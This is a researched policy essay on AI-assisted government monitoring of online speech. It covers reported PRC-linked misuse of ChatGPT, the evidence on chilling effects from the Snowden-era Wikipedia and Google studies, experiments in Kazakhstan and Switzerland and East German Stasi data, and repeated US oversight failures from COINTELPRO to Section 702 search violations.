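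The same accounts did use ChatGPT itself to translate and analyse screenshots, including some of announcements of protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. People who claimed to serve the Chinese authorities were therefore using a language model to analyse political speech, but they were pasting in the images by hand.

OpenAI later found similar requests to ChatGPT, which it described in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025). One user wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another, probably connected to a government entity, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. Some requests were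 about particular critics. One user asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information that answered neither question.

By June 2026, the requests had become a little more ambitious. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system. They asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, had told CNN the previous autumn that the Communist Party was not new to surveillance,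 "but now they've heard of AI", as KION reported.

None of these documents describes what happened to the people being watched. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is the main source on that, and it covers a single user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had ChatGPT polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics. The reports referred to the systematic use of AI for monitoring and profiling. They claimed that one province had 300 people working on such operations, and that teams there had experimented with an image recognition program and two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

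In one report, the user described how a young woman in China was arrested and interrogated on suspicion of tweeting support for Taiwan. Other reports described officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Abroad, the operators allegedly provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then reported his replies as violations thousands of times. X had restricted his account by late November 2025.

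OpenAI's investigators found public traces of several of these operations. The user had described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and they found a real site with a matching, unusual title. A fake death notice for another dissident had also spread online, as the user described. These matches make the user's reports more credible, but they concern harassment rather than monitoring. OpenAI couldn't confirm the use of DeepSeek or Qwen, and its only source for the woman's arrest is the user. As far as OpenAI recounts, the user didn't explain how police had traced the tweet to her or whether AI had found it.

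OpenAI isn't a neutral observer, since it competes with the makers of DeepSeek and Qwen and presents its reports as part of a case for "democratic AI". It also sees only the people who get around its block on China, and it called its October findings "a limited snapshot". OpenAI would have no record of an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers unless the agency's staff asked ChatGPT for help with the code, as the people who built the Qianyue tool did.

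### What turns a label into harm

HSI analysts wrote the reports on student protesters, and Wilkins notes that HSI is also one of the two ICE units that monitor posts about the agency. Yet Öztürk spent six weeks in detention, while Gonyea refused to sign a warning and apparently faced no charge. Officials' legal powers explain much of the difference. The State Department can cancel a visa without proving a crime, and ICE can then detain the visa holder. A citizen who insults ICE has broken no law, so the agency can investigate and intimidate her but would need a prosecutor, and eventually a jury, to punish her.

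The tactics in the status reports differ greatly by location, perhaps because Chinese police have sweeping powers at home and almost none abroad. The woman in China faced arrest, while the operators attacked critics overseas mostly with insults, fake accounts and false complaints. According to the user, they once posed as US immigration officials, who can have foreigners detained, and warned a dissident apparently living in the United States that his or her public statements had broken the law.

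Officials also need to know whom to act against. Visa applicants identify themselves, and Öztürk had put her name on her article. A pseudonymous critic of ICE is harder to identify, so the agency pays contractors to compile names and addresses, and DHS sends subpoenas to platforms. Language models could make the most difference in identifying people, because a cheap automated search of public pages can sometimes replace a subpoena that a platform or a court might question.

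The US government had the power to cancel visas, and access to names, for years before 2025. The State Department has required most visa applicants to list their social media accounts since 2019, and government reviewers repeatedly found the information of little use. The visible change in 2025 was that senior officials wanted to cancel visas over speech. They did so using names from a website, tips from the public and a team of analysts. Software may have played a larger part than the testimony revealed, since agencies have reasons to keep their methods secret, but officials didn't need it in the known cases.

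Officials like these have less reason to worry about accuracy than a prosecutor, who may lose in court after mistaking a joke for a threat. If a consular officer mistakes sarcasm for hatred of America, the officer turns away an applicant who probably can't appeal.

The tiger team depended on somebody else to supply its 5,000 names, but with a language model it could find names itself. About 15 million people list their accounts on visa applications every year. At November 2026 prices, GPT-6 Luna could label 500 posts by each of them for about $170,000 in total, not counting the cost of collecting the posts. If it flagged 1% of the applicants, the government would have 150,000 people to look into, thirty times as many as in 2025. Analysts couldn't write careful reports on that many people, but an agency that only has to refuse an application could do so based on the label alone.

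## What surveillance does to speech

Most people who list their accounts on a visa application will never lose a visa over a post. Some will still delete old jokes, leave a group or stop writing about politics, because they can't tell what an officer would dislike. This chilling effect may reach far more people than official action. It is also much harder to measure, since nobody can count the posts people decided not to write.

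### Why people keep quiet

The classic explanation for chilling effects is fear of punishment. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer described a chilling effect in 1978 as an "act of deterrence", according to *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*. A law that threatens prison for "extremist" posts deters extremists, but also anyone unsure whether a post counts. Someone who would probably win in court may still say nothing, because winning takes time and money and judges make mistakes.

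Vague rules make this worse. A ban on five particular slogans leaves people free to say everything else, but a visa applicant who has read that the government objects to "hostile attitudes" towards American culture has to guess which posts would count.

People also fear consequences other than prosecution. Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, pointed to embarrassment, identity theft and the risk that the authorities will label someone a deviant. He compared surveillance to pollution because it encourages self-censorship, which harms society as a whole.

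Jonathon Penney, who studies law and technology, puts more weight on the pressure to conform. Penney (2022) set out a general theory of chilling effects, which he followed with a book. He and Bruce Schneier summarised the book in an article on AI surveillance for Schneier on Security. They argue that people who feel watched become "more conformist and compliant", and that uncertainty, personalisation and the watcher's authority strengthen the effect.

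Fear of punishment should stop people from saying risky things, and pressure to conform could also make them say safe things they don't believe. *Evade and Deceive?*, a survey experiment in Japan, puts the possible responses on a spectrum that includes falsifying one's opinions, self-censorship and opting out altogether. Counting posts alone would miss people who falsify their opinions, since they may post as much as ever.

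### Which part of the decision cheap monitoring changes

In a simple model, a person speaks when

B > p × C

Here B is the benefit of speaking, p is the perceived chance that somebody will notice and punish the speaker, and C is the harm the punishment would do to the speaker. The chance p is the chance that a monitor notices the post multiplied by the chance that an official then punishes the speaker. Cheap monitoring mainly raises the chance of notice.

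Suppose a foreign student would post a complaint about ICE only if her risk of losing her visa were below one in a thousand. A team of 15 people who together read 7,200 randomly chosen posts a day, out of 500 million, would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of seeing hers. If officials revoked the writer's visa for one in a hundred of the complaints the team saw, her overall risk would be about one in seven million, and she would post. If a model flagged every complaint and officials revoked visas at the same rate, her risk would be one in a hundred, and she would not post.

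The example exaggerates the change. Human monitors use keywords to find complaints like hers, rather than picking posts at random. Officials also have limited time. If they can punish only a fixed number of people, noticing more complaints doesn't raise the average critic's risk, although it gives officials more critics to choose from. That limit is weakest where punishing someone takes little time, as when an officer can refuse a visa.

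According to the model, people with a lot to lose and people who don't care much about the subject go quiet first, while a committed activist with a secure passport keeps posting. The model can also cover conformity if C includes the disapproval of friends and colleagues, which no official has to impose. B can fall too, because a call to join a protest is worth less when everyone expects others to stay home.

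### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about the National Security Agency's surveillance of the internet. The surveillance had been going on for years, so researchers could look for changes in people's behaviour that came from learning about it.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched the terrorism keywords that DHS analysts used to monitor social media, which included "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack" but also "Nigeria" and "pirates". Together the articles drew more than 81 million views. Their combined monthly average fell by about 19% after the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

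A simple average can mislead if views were already rising or falling, so Penney fitted this equation to the data:

Views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. β₁ is the monthly trend before the disclosures, β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterward.

Two wars in Gaza complicated the results. The article on Hamas usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.22 million in July 2014. With that article included, total views dropped suddenly by more than 30%, but the trend didn't change significantly. Without it, the sudden drop was 24%, and growth of about 41,000 views a month turned into a decline of about 26,000. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on the reasonable choice to leave out one article.

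Penney also checked whether other articles had lost readers at the same time.

| Wikipedia articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 47 related to terrorism, without "Hamas" | −24% | Growth became decline |
| 30 of those that raters found most sensitive | −26% | Growth became decline |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | −19% | No significant change |
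| 34 on infrastructure | −2% | No significant change |
| 26 of the most popular | About −7% | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | No significant change |

More than half of the drop in the terrorism articles may therefore reflect a general fall in traffic. The domestic security group is also a less helpful comparison than Penney suggests. In the text he calls its 19% drop statistically insignificant, but his appendix gives a p-value of 0.010, meaning a change that large would be unlikely to occur by chance. When he corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the drop in this group shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the drop in the most sensitive terrorism articles stayed at 25%. Depending on the method, traffic to the terrorism articles fell by 7 to 18 percentage points more than traffic to the security articles.

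The timing may also exaggerate the effect. In April 2013, two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon, which presumably sent readers to articles about terrorism and explosives. Part of the drop in June could be that interest fading. Penney's data were also page views rather than counts of people, and didn't show which country the views came from. Some readers may have found the same information elsewhere.

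Penney had 415 internet users rate how sensitive the subjects were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.95 for how likely they thought reading about a subject was to get them into trouble with the government, and 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Since they expected little trouble, Penney doubts that fear of prosecution fully explains the drop. The 2.62 average is still below the scale's midpoint of 3, so the typical rater leaned slightly towards reading the article anyway.

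Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked for a similar effect in Google searches. They asked people to rate how sensitive 282 search terms were, then followed those terms in 11 countries. They found that searches for sensitive terms had fallen, by about 5% in the version that Penney cites. Tucker later wrote that there had been many reasons to expect no effect, according to Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. A later version of the paper covered the United States and 40 of its trading partners, according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*.

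StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes a small but definite change in Americans' searches, and calls a headline claiming that they had "stopped searching on forbidden words" a wild exaggeration. The change may also have been brief, since Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches for these words returned to their normal pace after a few months. Google's public data measure a term's popularity relative to other searches, so a term can decline in the data even as more people search for it.

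Both studies measured what people looked up, not what they said. People expect some privacy when they read an encyclopedia, whereas anyone who posts in public has already accepted that strangers may read the post. The effect on posts could therefore be smaller, but it could also be larger, because a critical post reveals much more about a person's opinions than a visit to an article.

In a later example, the possible punishment changed rather than people's knowledge of surveillance. In 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and records of a pregnancy could become evidence of a crime in some states. Penney and others (2025) found that views of Wikipedia articles about period-tracking apps fell after the ruling, according to *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026). In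 the model, a rise in C would produce this drop.

### Surveys and experiments

Surveys are the simplest way to find out whether people censor themselves. In a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, 87% of American adults had heard about the Snowden stories, according to Strategic Study India (2016). Of that group, about a third said they had changed their internet or phone habits. In the same group, 13% said they avoided certain terms online, or about one in nine of all American adults, and 14% said they were speaking in person more often instead of by phone.

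Experiments can show whether surveillance causes a change in speech by reminding a random half of the participants that they may be watched. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff ran the best-known one in January 2015, with 255 Americans. First, 121 of them read that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. She then showed all 255 an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State and asked how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own post on the subject.

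The reminder had no effect on the group as a whole and no clear effect on people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. Stoycheff found an effect only after also accounting for whether people thought surveillance was justified. Opponents of surveillance hardly reacted, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. Supporters spoke up more when they believed they were in the majority and less when they believed they were in the minority, and people in between did the same to a lesser degree.

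This pattern fits conformity better than fear, because people who approve of surveillance presumably don't expect it to hurt them. But it comes from dividing 255 people by three characteristics at once, so it could easily be a fluke. The Cato Institute writes that awareness of surveillance "significantly suppresses minority political expression online", without mentioning that the effect depended on people's attitudes to surveillance.

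A much larger experiment in Kazakhstan gives a clearer result. The government there monitors traffic at internet providers, cracks down on tools that hide it and requires people to register SIM cards with a government ID (Karpa, *Surveillance Silences the Informed*). In November 2023, 5,025 people answered a survey that contained both sensitive and harmless questions. They were randomly assigned to first read a reminder of government surveillance, an assurance of privacy or neither. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) concludes that the reminder discouraged political expression. It lowered the response rate on sensitive questions by about three percentage points. The effect was strongest among people who followed foreign media, and the assurance of privacy made no difference.

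Three points is a small effect, but the experiment measured only the effect of reminding people about the surveillance. Most people in Kazakhstan probably knew about it already, and those it had already silenced would have declined to answer with or without the reminder. Skipping a survey question is also easier than giving up an argument with friends or a political career, so the result can't be used directly to estimate how many posts surveillance prevents.

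In Switzerland, Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran a longitudinal experiment with a representative sample and found that awareness that companies and governments routinely collect personal data caused self-censorship. Women, older people and the less educated felt less comfortable overall, but the researchers found no evidence that awareness affected them more than others.

Daoust-Braun and colleagues surveyed 898 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland about searching for information, expressing opinions and disclosing personal details. People who more often noticed data collection expected more bad consequences and reported holding back more. The researchers found no support for their hypothesis that the effect might be weaker among people who had a strong need to be online or whose friends expected it of them. They surveyed each person only once, so the link may exist because anxious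 people both notice more data collection and post less. They conclude from their review of earlier studies that awareness of data collection tends to have small effects.

Other studies have found no effect, or the opposite effect. Penney cites an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk of online exposure didn't make people avoid embarrassing behaviour. In a 2003 survey, people with minority opinions who believed the government was monitoring the internet took part in more online politics than others. Perhaps monitoring provoked them, or activists are more likely to suspect that someone is watching.

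### Heavier surveillance in East Germany and southern and eastern Africa

East Germany offers some evidence of what decades of surveillance do to a society, which a brief reminder can't show. In the 1980s, about 1% of its population secretly informed for the Ministry for State Security, the Stasi. These informers were ordinary people who reported on their colleagues, neighbours and friends.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so simply comparing places with many and few informers would be misleading. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. The central government made nearly all political decisions for the whole country, but each district's Stasi office decided how densely to spy on its territory, so these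 counties were similar in most ways but could have very different numbers of informers. To exclude the influence of a county's own peculiarities, the paper predicts its number of informers from the average in the rest of its district.

Lichter and colleagues then looked at surveys of the same areas after reunification. Where informer density was one standard deviation higher (a bit more than a third of the average), trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower. People there earned €84 a month less and had spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. The researchers checked these results against administrative records of wages and turnout. The version they published in 2021 confirms that the loss of trust persisted.

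This study is probably the best evidence that surveillance can do lasting damage, but it doesn't measure speech. The Stasi also relied on people informing on their friends. Someone who learns that a friend informed on them has good reason to distrust other friends, but software that reads public posts doesn't create that reason, so the political effects seem more likely than the loss of trust to carry over to automated monitoring. Since the study compares areas with more and fewer informers, it also can't show what East Germany would have been like with none.

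Interviews can reveal changes that surveys don't ask about. Stevens et al. (2023), in *I started seeing shadows everywhere*, describe varied chilling effects in Zimbabwe and argue that research on surveillance there can help anticipate problems with AI elsewhere. In Zimbabwe and Uganda, the authorities combine physical observation with digital methods, so interviews can't isolate the effect of any one technique. They also can't show how common a reaction is, because researchers choose people who are likely to have experienced surveillance.

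### Noncitizens and their unions in the United States

For noncitizens in the United States, C can mean detention and deportation. If the model is right, they should react much more strongly than the Swiss internet users or the Americans in Stoycheff's experiment.

Three unions, UAW, CWA and AFT, allege in a lawsuit against the State Department and DHS that noncitizens across the country are deleting accounts, making public ones private, erasing old posts and staying away from protests that someone might photograph. The unions say US citizens are also keeping quiet, for fear of drawing attention to noncitizen relatives, friends and colleagues.

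The unions say their own work has suffered. According to the complaint, members have resigned from leadership roles, stopped identifying themselves publicly with the union and avoided taking part in union elections, and some prospective members have decided not to join.

The unions gathered these accounts for a lawsuit in which they have to show that the government harmed them, so they had reason to look for frightened members but not for members who post as before. They also can't say what share of their noncitizen members have gone quiet, because none of the three collects information on citizenship. The UAW alone represents about 120,000 workers in higher education, so even hundreds of sincere accounts could come from a small minority.

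Some of the allegations are easier to check than survey answers because resignations, union membership and turnout in union elections leave records. If resignations rose and membership and turnout fell after March 2025 in branches with many foreign researchers, while all three stayed level in other branches, that would be much stronger evidence than the accounts alone.

### Objections to the evidence

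Surveys may exaggerate the chilling effect of surveillance. People who say that government spying has changed their habits do so partly in protest, and people who claim to care about privacy often do little to protect it, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Different surveys have also used different questions, and there was no tested set until *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) introduced one in May 2026.

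Page views and searches avoid this problem because they record what people did. Surveys can also understate fear, since people who are afraid of the government may not admit it to a stranger. In Kazakhstan, the most cautious people presumably refused to take part.

The Wikipedia and Google studies record behaviour, but other events around the time of the Snowden disclosures in June 2013 could have affected it. Experiments rule this out by assigning reminders of surveillance at random, though they measure milder behaviour. The findings from Kazakhstan and Switzerland make it more plausible that the disclosures caused part of the drop on Wikipedia, but they don't make Penney's estimate of its size any more reliable.

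Another objection is that surveillance should deter some speech. Most people would call it a success if a man decided not to threaten a judge because someone might be reading. None of the main studies can separate deterred threats from deterred lawful speech, but reading an encyclopedia is lawful, and very few of the people who stopped reading could have been planning an attack.

In their article for Schneier on Security, Penney and Schneier argue that deterring unlawful conduct can also do harm. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely thought immoral, and attitudes changed partly because some people ignored the rules. This argument applies to enforcement of any kind and doesn't help decide which laws deserve to be enforced, but it is a good reason to worry about systems that would catch every violation.

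Finally, hundreds of millions of people still post about politics, knowing that somebody may be watching. This can happen even when surveillance has a chilling effect, as the Hamas article shows. In July 2014, a year after the disclosures, its readership rose to about 17 times the usual level because a war had given people a strong reason to read it. When B is high enough, a small p stops few people. Penney suggests that those readers may also have been newcomers who knew or cared less about surveillance.

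The total number of posts is a poor measure of the harm. If 3% of people stop discussing a sensitive subject, the total hardly changes, but the loss is serious if they are the people who know most about it. The result for followers of foreign media in Kazakhstan suggests they could be. In the United States, a debate about deportation could remain very active after most of the people who might be deported had stopped taking part.

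### When the reader is a model

*Under AI Watch* (Ezzeddine and Bayerl, 2024) comes closest to a direct test of AI monitoring. The researchers asked 30 people to use their own Facebook accounts on three pages, about animals, British politics and crime in Yorkshire. Each page had eight tasks, such as joining, commenting and writing a post. The researchers kept reminding participants that algorithms were monitoring Facebook and that they could refuse any task.

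The reminders made little difference. No one doubted that AI was monitoring them, but participants mostly refused tasks for other reasons, such as what their friends would think if they shared a kitten picture. Many worried more about getting a lot of targeted ads than about the police. Most were more willing to do tasks on the crime page than on the politics page, and several said they had nothing to hide from the police.

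The study is weak evidence that AI monitoring is harmless. It had no control group that worked without reminders, and participants shared their screens with a researcher, which is itself a form of surveillance. All 30 participants had university degrees. According to the paper's text, 21 of them worked in security-related jobs, but its table implies eight. The study didn't concern language models specifically, and there may not yet be a larger test with a control group.

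For now, the older studies are a reasonable guide to some effects of language models. Wikipedia readers in 2013 didn't know whether a person or a program might examine their visits, and many seem to have reacted anyway. The added effect of a model should depend on what people already believed about monitoring. People who assume that software already reads everything, as Ezzeddine and Bayerl's participants did, have little reason to change their behavior, while those who relied on going unnoticed among many users, or on a pseudonym or code word, have much more.

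Language models also make old posts riskier. Someone who posted a joke in 2015 no longer benefits from it, but a model can still find it and add it to a profile of them. Deleting the joke helps only if nobody has copied it. Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026) reports Penney's comment to Tech Policy Press that the fear of a profile that follows people forever can have a "profound chill".

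Errors could chill speech too. If a classifier is often wrong about sarcasm or a dialect, people who write that way run a risk even when they say nothing objectionable. Speakers of African American English would then have more reason than others to keep quiet or change how they write. This follows from the model and the known errors of classifiers, but the studies described here didn't test it.

The US democracy watchdog Freedom House lowered its internet freedom score for the United States in 2025, partly because of federal plans to monitor social media with AI, according to *Stop the Chill* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group wants Congress to restrict such tools. The score reflects Freedom House's judgement of conditions in the country and does not measure what people have stopped saying.

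Surveillance can chill speech only if people know about it or suspect it, because p is the chance as the speaker sees it. The terrorism articles were still gaining readers in early 2013, even though the NSA's programmes had been running for years. ICE's plan to monitor posts about the agency can't have had much effect on people who hadn't heard of it. But a widely reported threat to cancel visas can silence people even if the software behind it barely works.

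An agency therefore has a reason to hide its monitoring if it wants to catch plotters, and to advertise it if it wants to silence critics. Reformers want agencies to disclose their programmes, but disclosure may itself discourage speech. Agencies could publish their safeguards at the same time, though in Kazakhstan an assurance of privacy did not make people more willing to answer.

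## Why oversight of past monitoring programmes failed

People have good reason to doubt official assurances about privacy. American agencies have repeatedly broken their own monitoring rules, and the public has often found out years later from a leak.

Several groups check US monitoring programmes, but nearly all of them depend on the agency running the programme to tell them what it has done. The agency writes internal rules about what its staff may collect, search for and keep, and its lawyers and auditors enforce them. An inspector general, who works inside the department but also reports to Congress, investigates misconduct. For some programmes, a court has to approve the rules in advance. Committees of Congress question officials and influence the budget, and agencies publish statistics so that the public can see roughly what they are doing.

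### The FBI and the Army in the 1960s

Much of this system dates from the 1970s, when a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. Its 1976 reports described COINTELPRO, a set of secret FBI programmes that ran from 1956 to 1971. The FBI first aimed them at the Communist Party and later at the Ku Klux Klan, Black political organisations and the student left. Besides watching these groups, agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and stirred up conflict between rival groups. The Chinese police reports that OpenAI found describe some similar methods.

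The FBI also kept watching people long after it had any good reason to. It investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether Communists had influence there. Congressional auditors found that only 1.3% of about 17,500 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction. Attorneys general were supposed to supervise the FBI, but the Church Committee found that the bureau told them little about COINTELPRO and that they seldom asked. The FBI ended COINTELPRO soon after burglars broke into one of its Pennsylvania offices in March 1971 and sent files from it to newspapers.

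The Army's own programme had some 1,500 agents and files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, and it infiltrated civil rights, anti-war and women's groups. Its original purpose was fairly narrow, to tell commanders who might have to send troops into a riot what to expect. By the end, the Church Committee recounted, agents were attending a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because a local dissident might be there. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the programme in a magazine article in January 1970. Some of its subjects sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case, *Laird v. Tatum*, in 1972.

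Congress responded to these scandals by setting up permanent intelligence committees and passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. The act created a court that meets in secret to rule on surveillance requests, usually after hearing only from the government.

### The NSA's telephone records

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. From 2006, the FISA court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered business records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that every phone record in the country was relevant, because analysts needed them all to find the few that mattered.

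The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed NSA analysts to search bulk phone records only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In early 2009, the government admitted that the NSA had been checking incoming records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The judges had renewed the programme for more than two years based on the government's inaccurate descriptions of it.

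Even the searches that followed the rules reached much further than the published figures suggested. The NSA searched for fewer than 300 phone numbers in 2012, but its analysts could follow contacts three steps out from each one. If every phone had 75 new contacts, one search would cover 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000, phones at the third step alone.

Secrecy also prevented legislators who knew about the programme from correcting officials. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was false because he sat on the intelligence committee, but he couldn't say so without revealing classified information. Three months later, the documents Snowden leaked showed that the NSA did collect such data.

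For years, nobody outside the government could ask whether the NSA's collection of phone records worked. Officials later said that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a watchdog that Congress set up after the 2001 attacks, examined this claim using classified files. In January 2014, it reported that it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack.

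### Reports on journalists in Portland

The Portland case is closer to the monitoring of online speech, because the officials were reading public posts. In July 2020, while federal officers were confronting protesters in Portland, Oregon, the DHS intelligence office was supposed to look for threats to federal buildings and staff. It also sent other agencies reports on two journalists, Mike Baker of the *New York Times* and Benjamin Wittes, editor of the legal site Lawfare. Both had published leaked DHS documents, and the reports summarised their tweets about the documents.

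The *Washington Post* revealed the reports on 30 July, and the acting secretary ordered the office to stop collecting information on journalists. A review by DHS lawyers then found that the office had also compiled background reports on protesters, that many of the people doing the work were inexperienced, and that the office's chief had pressed staff to attribute violence to "antifa" without enough evidence. The office already had rules against monitoring people solely for their lawful speech, but nobody outside DHS had to approve its reports, and they stopped only after a leak.

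### How Section 702 collects Americans' messages

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008, has far more oversight. It lets the government require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. Targets only have to be likely to have information about terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation or, since 2025, the international drug trade, and don't have to be suspected of a crime. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023. The FISA court reviews the agencies' rules once a year but doesn't approve individual targets.

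When a target exchanges emails with an American, the government gets both sides of the conversation. Officials call this "incidental" collection, and the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. If each target wrote to three different Americans, the total would be more than a million people. PCLOB's staff correctly say that the programme isn't bulk collection, because analysts choose each target individually, but this is a poor guide to how many other people's messages the government collects.

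The FBI receives messages from only about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations. Its agents can search these messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. To run a search, an agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid bringing up other material unnecessarily.

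FBI agents broke these rules on a large scale. An encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, lists more than 70,000 searches in March 2017 connected with security reviews of people who needed access to FBI buildings. It also reports that the Justice Department judged more than 278,000 searches improper, and that the problems peaked between late 2020 and early 2021. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), agents lacked proper grounds when they searched for protesters of various political views, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FISA court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

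Some of these searches look political, but many agents apparently just misunderstood the rules. Justice Department auditors often found such misunderstandings, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The auditors typically examined 90 days of searches at each FBI office they visited, and they visited some smaller offices only once every four years. An agent could therefore repeat the same mistake for years before anyone noticed.

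### Why the number of searches fell

The FBI now reports far fewer searches for Americans than in 2021, but part of the fall comes from changes in how it counts them.

| Year | Reported FBI searches for Americans | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | All searches, including repeats |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | All searches, including repeats |
| 2022, recounted | 119,383 | Different search terms |
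| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms |

The 2021 figure included about 1.9 million search terms for possible victims of foreign hackers. At the time, FBI software also searched Section 702 data unless an agent opted out. The FBI then changed the software so that agents had to opt in, as Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains. Counting each search term only once reduced the 2022 figure by about another 40%, without changing what agents did.

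The fall of 94% from 2022 to 2025 is better evidence of a real change because the counting method stayed the same. In 2024, Congress passed a law that requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each FBI search for an American and the Justice Department to audit it afterwards. In the first months under the law, 98.5% of the audited searches followed the rules. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that PCLOB's staff credit the reforms with deterring unnecessary searches. But "sensitive" searches, which include those for political, media and religious figures and organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Some of these may protect the people concerned from foreign spies, but the published figures don't show how many.

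The recent totals are also incomplete. From 2014, an FBI system had a filter that let agents narrow the results of a search to messages involving a particular participant, who could be an American. Nobody treated this as a new search, so agents didn't have to give a reason or get approval, and the software didn't record it. PCLOB published full reviews of Section 702 in 2014 and 2023, and the court reviewed the FBI's rules several times over the decade, but the Justice Department didn't question the filter until August 2024. In February 2025 it decided that using the filter was a search, and the FBI switched the filter off until it could log each use.

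PCLOB's staff think the risk to privacy was small because the filter nearly always showed messages that the first search had already found. But an agent who looks up a foreign suspect and then selects one of the suspect's American contacts has started to investigate the American, and the law requires approval and a record for that step. The Justice Department found no sign of abuse, but it lacked the historical data needed to check for it.

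The problem may not be over. On 17 March 2026, the FISA court issued a secret opinion. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, the court found that the FBI had been using another filter of this kind and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. In April, a senator told colleagues that the court had found major compliance problems and that the government was reportedly appealing (Congressional Record, 2026). The heads of the Senate intelligence committee asked for the opinion's release by 15 May, but the administration refused, Wyden (2026) told senators shortly before a scheduled vote on the programme. By law, such opinions must become public within 180 days (The American Prospect, 2026). That period ended in September, but the opinion was still unpublished in early December.

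### Congress lets the law expire

In 2024, the House came within one vote of requiring a warrant to read Americans' messages collected under Section 702. Congress instead renewed the law for only two years, then briefly extended it to 12 June 2026. The House failed to pass another extension the day before the deadline, and Section 702 lapsed for the first time since 2008. Members disagreed about reform, and talks had also broken down over President Trump's choice of a housing official for an intelligence post, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026).

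Collection continues anyway because the law's transition rules keep existing court orders in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The court had approved another year of surveillance in March, so collection can probably go on until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

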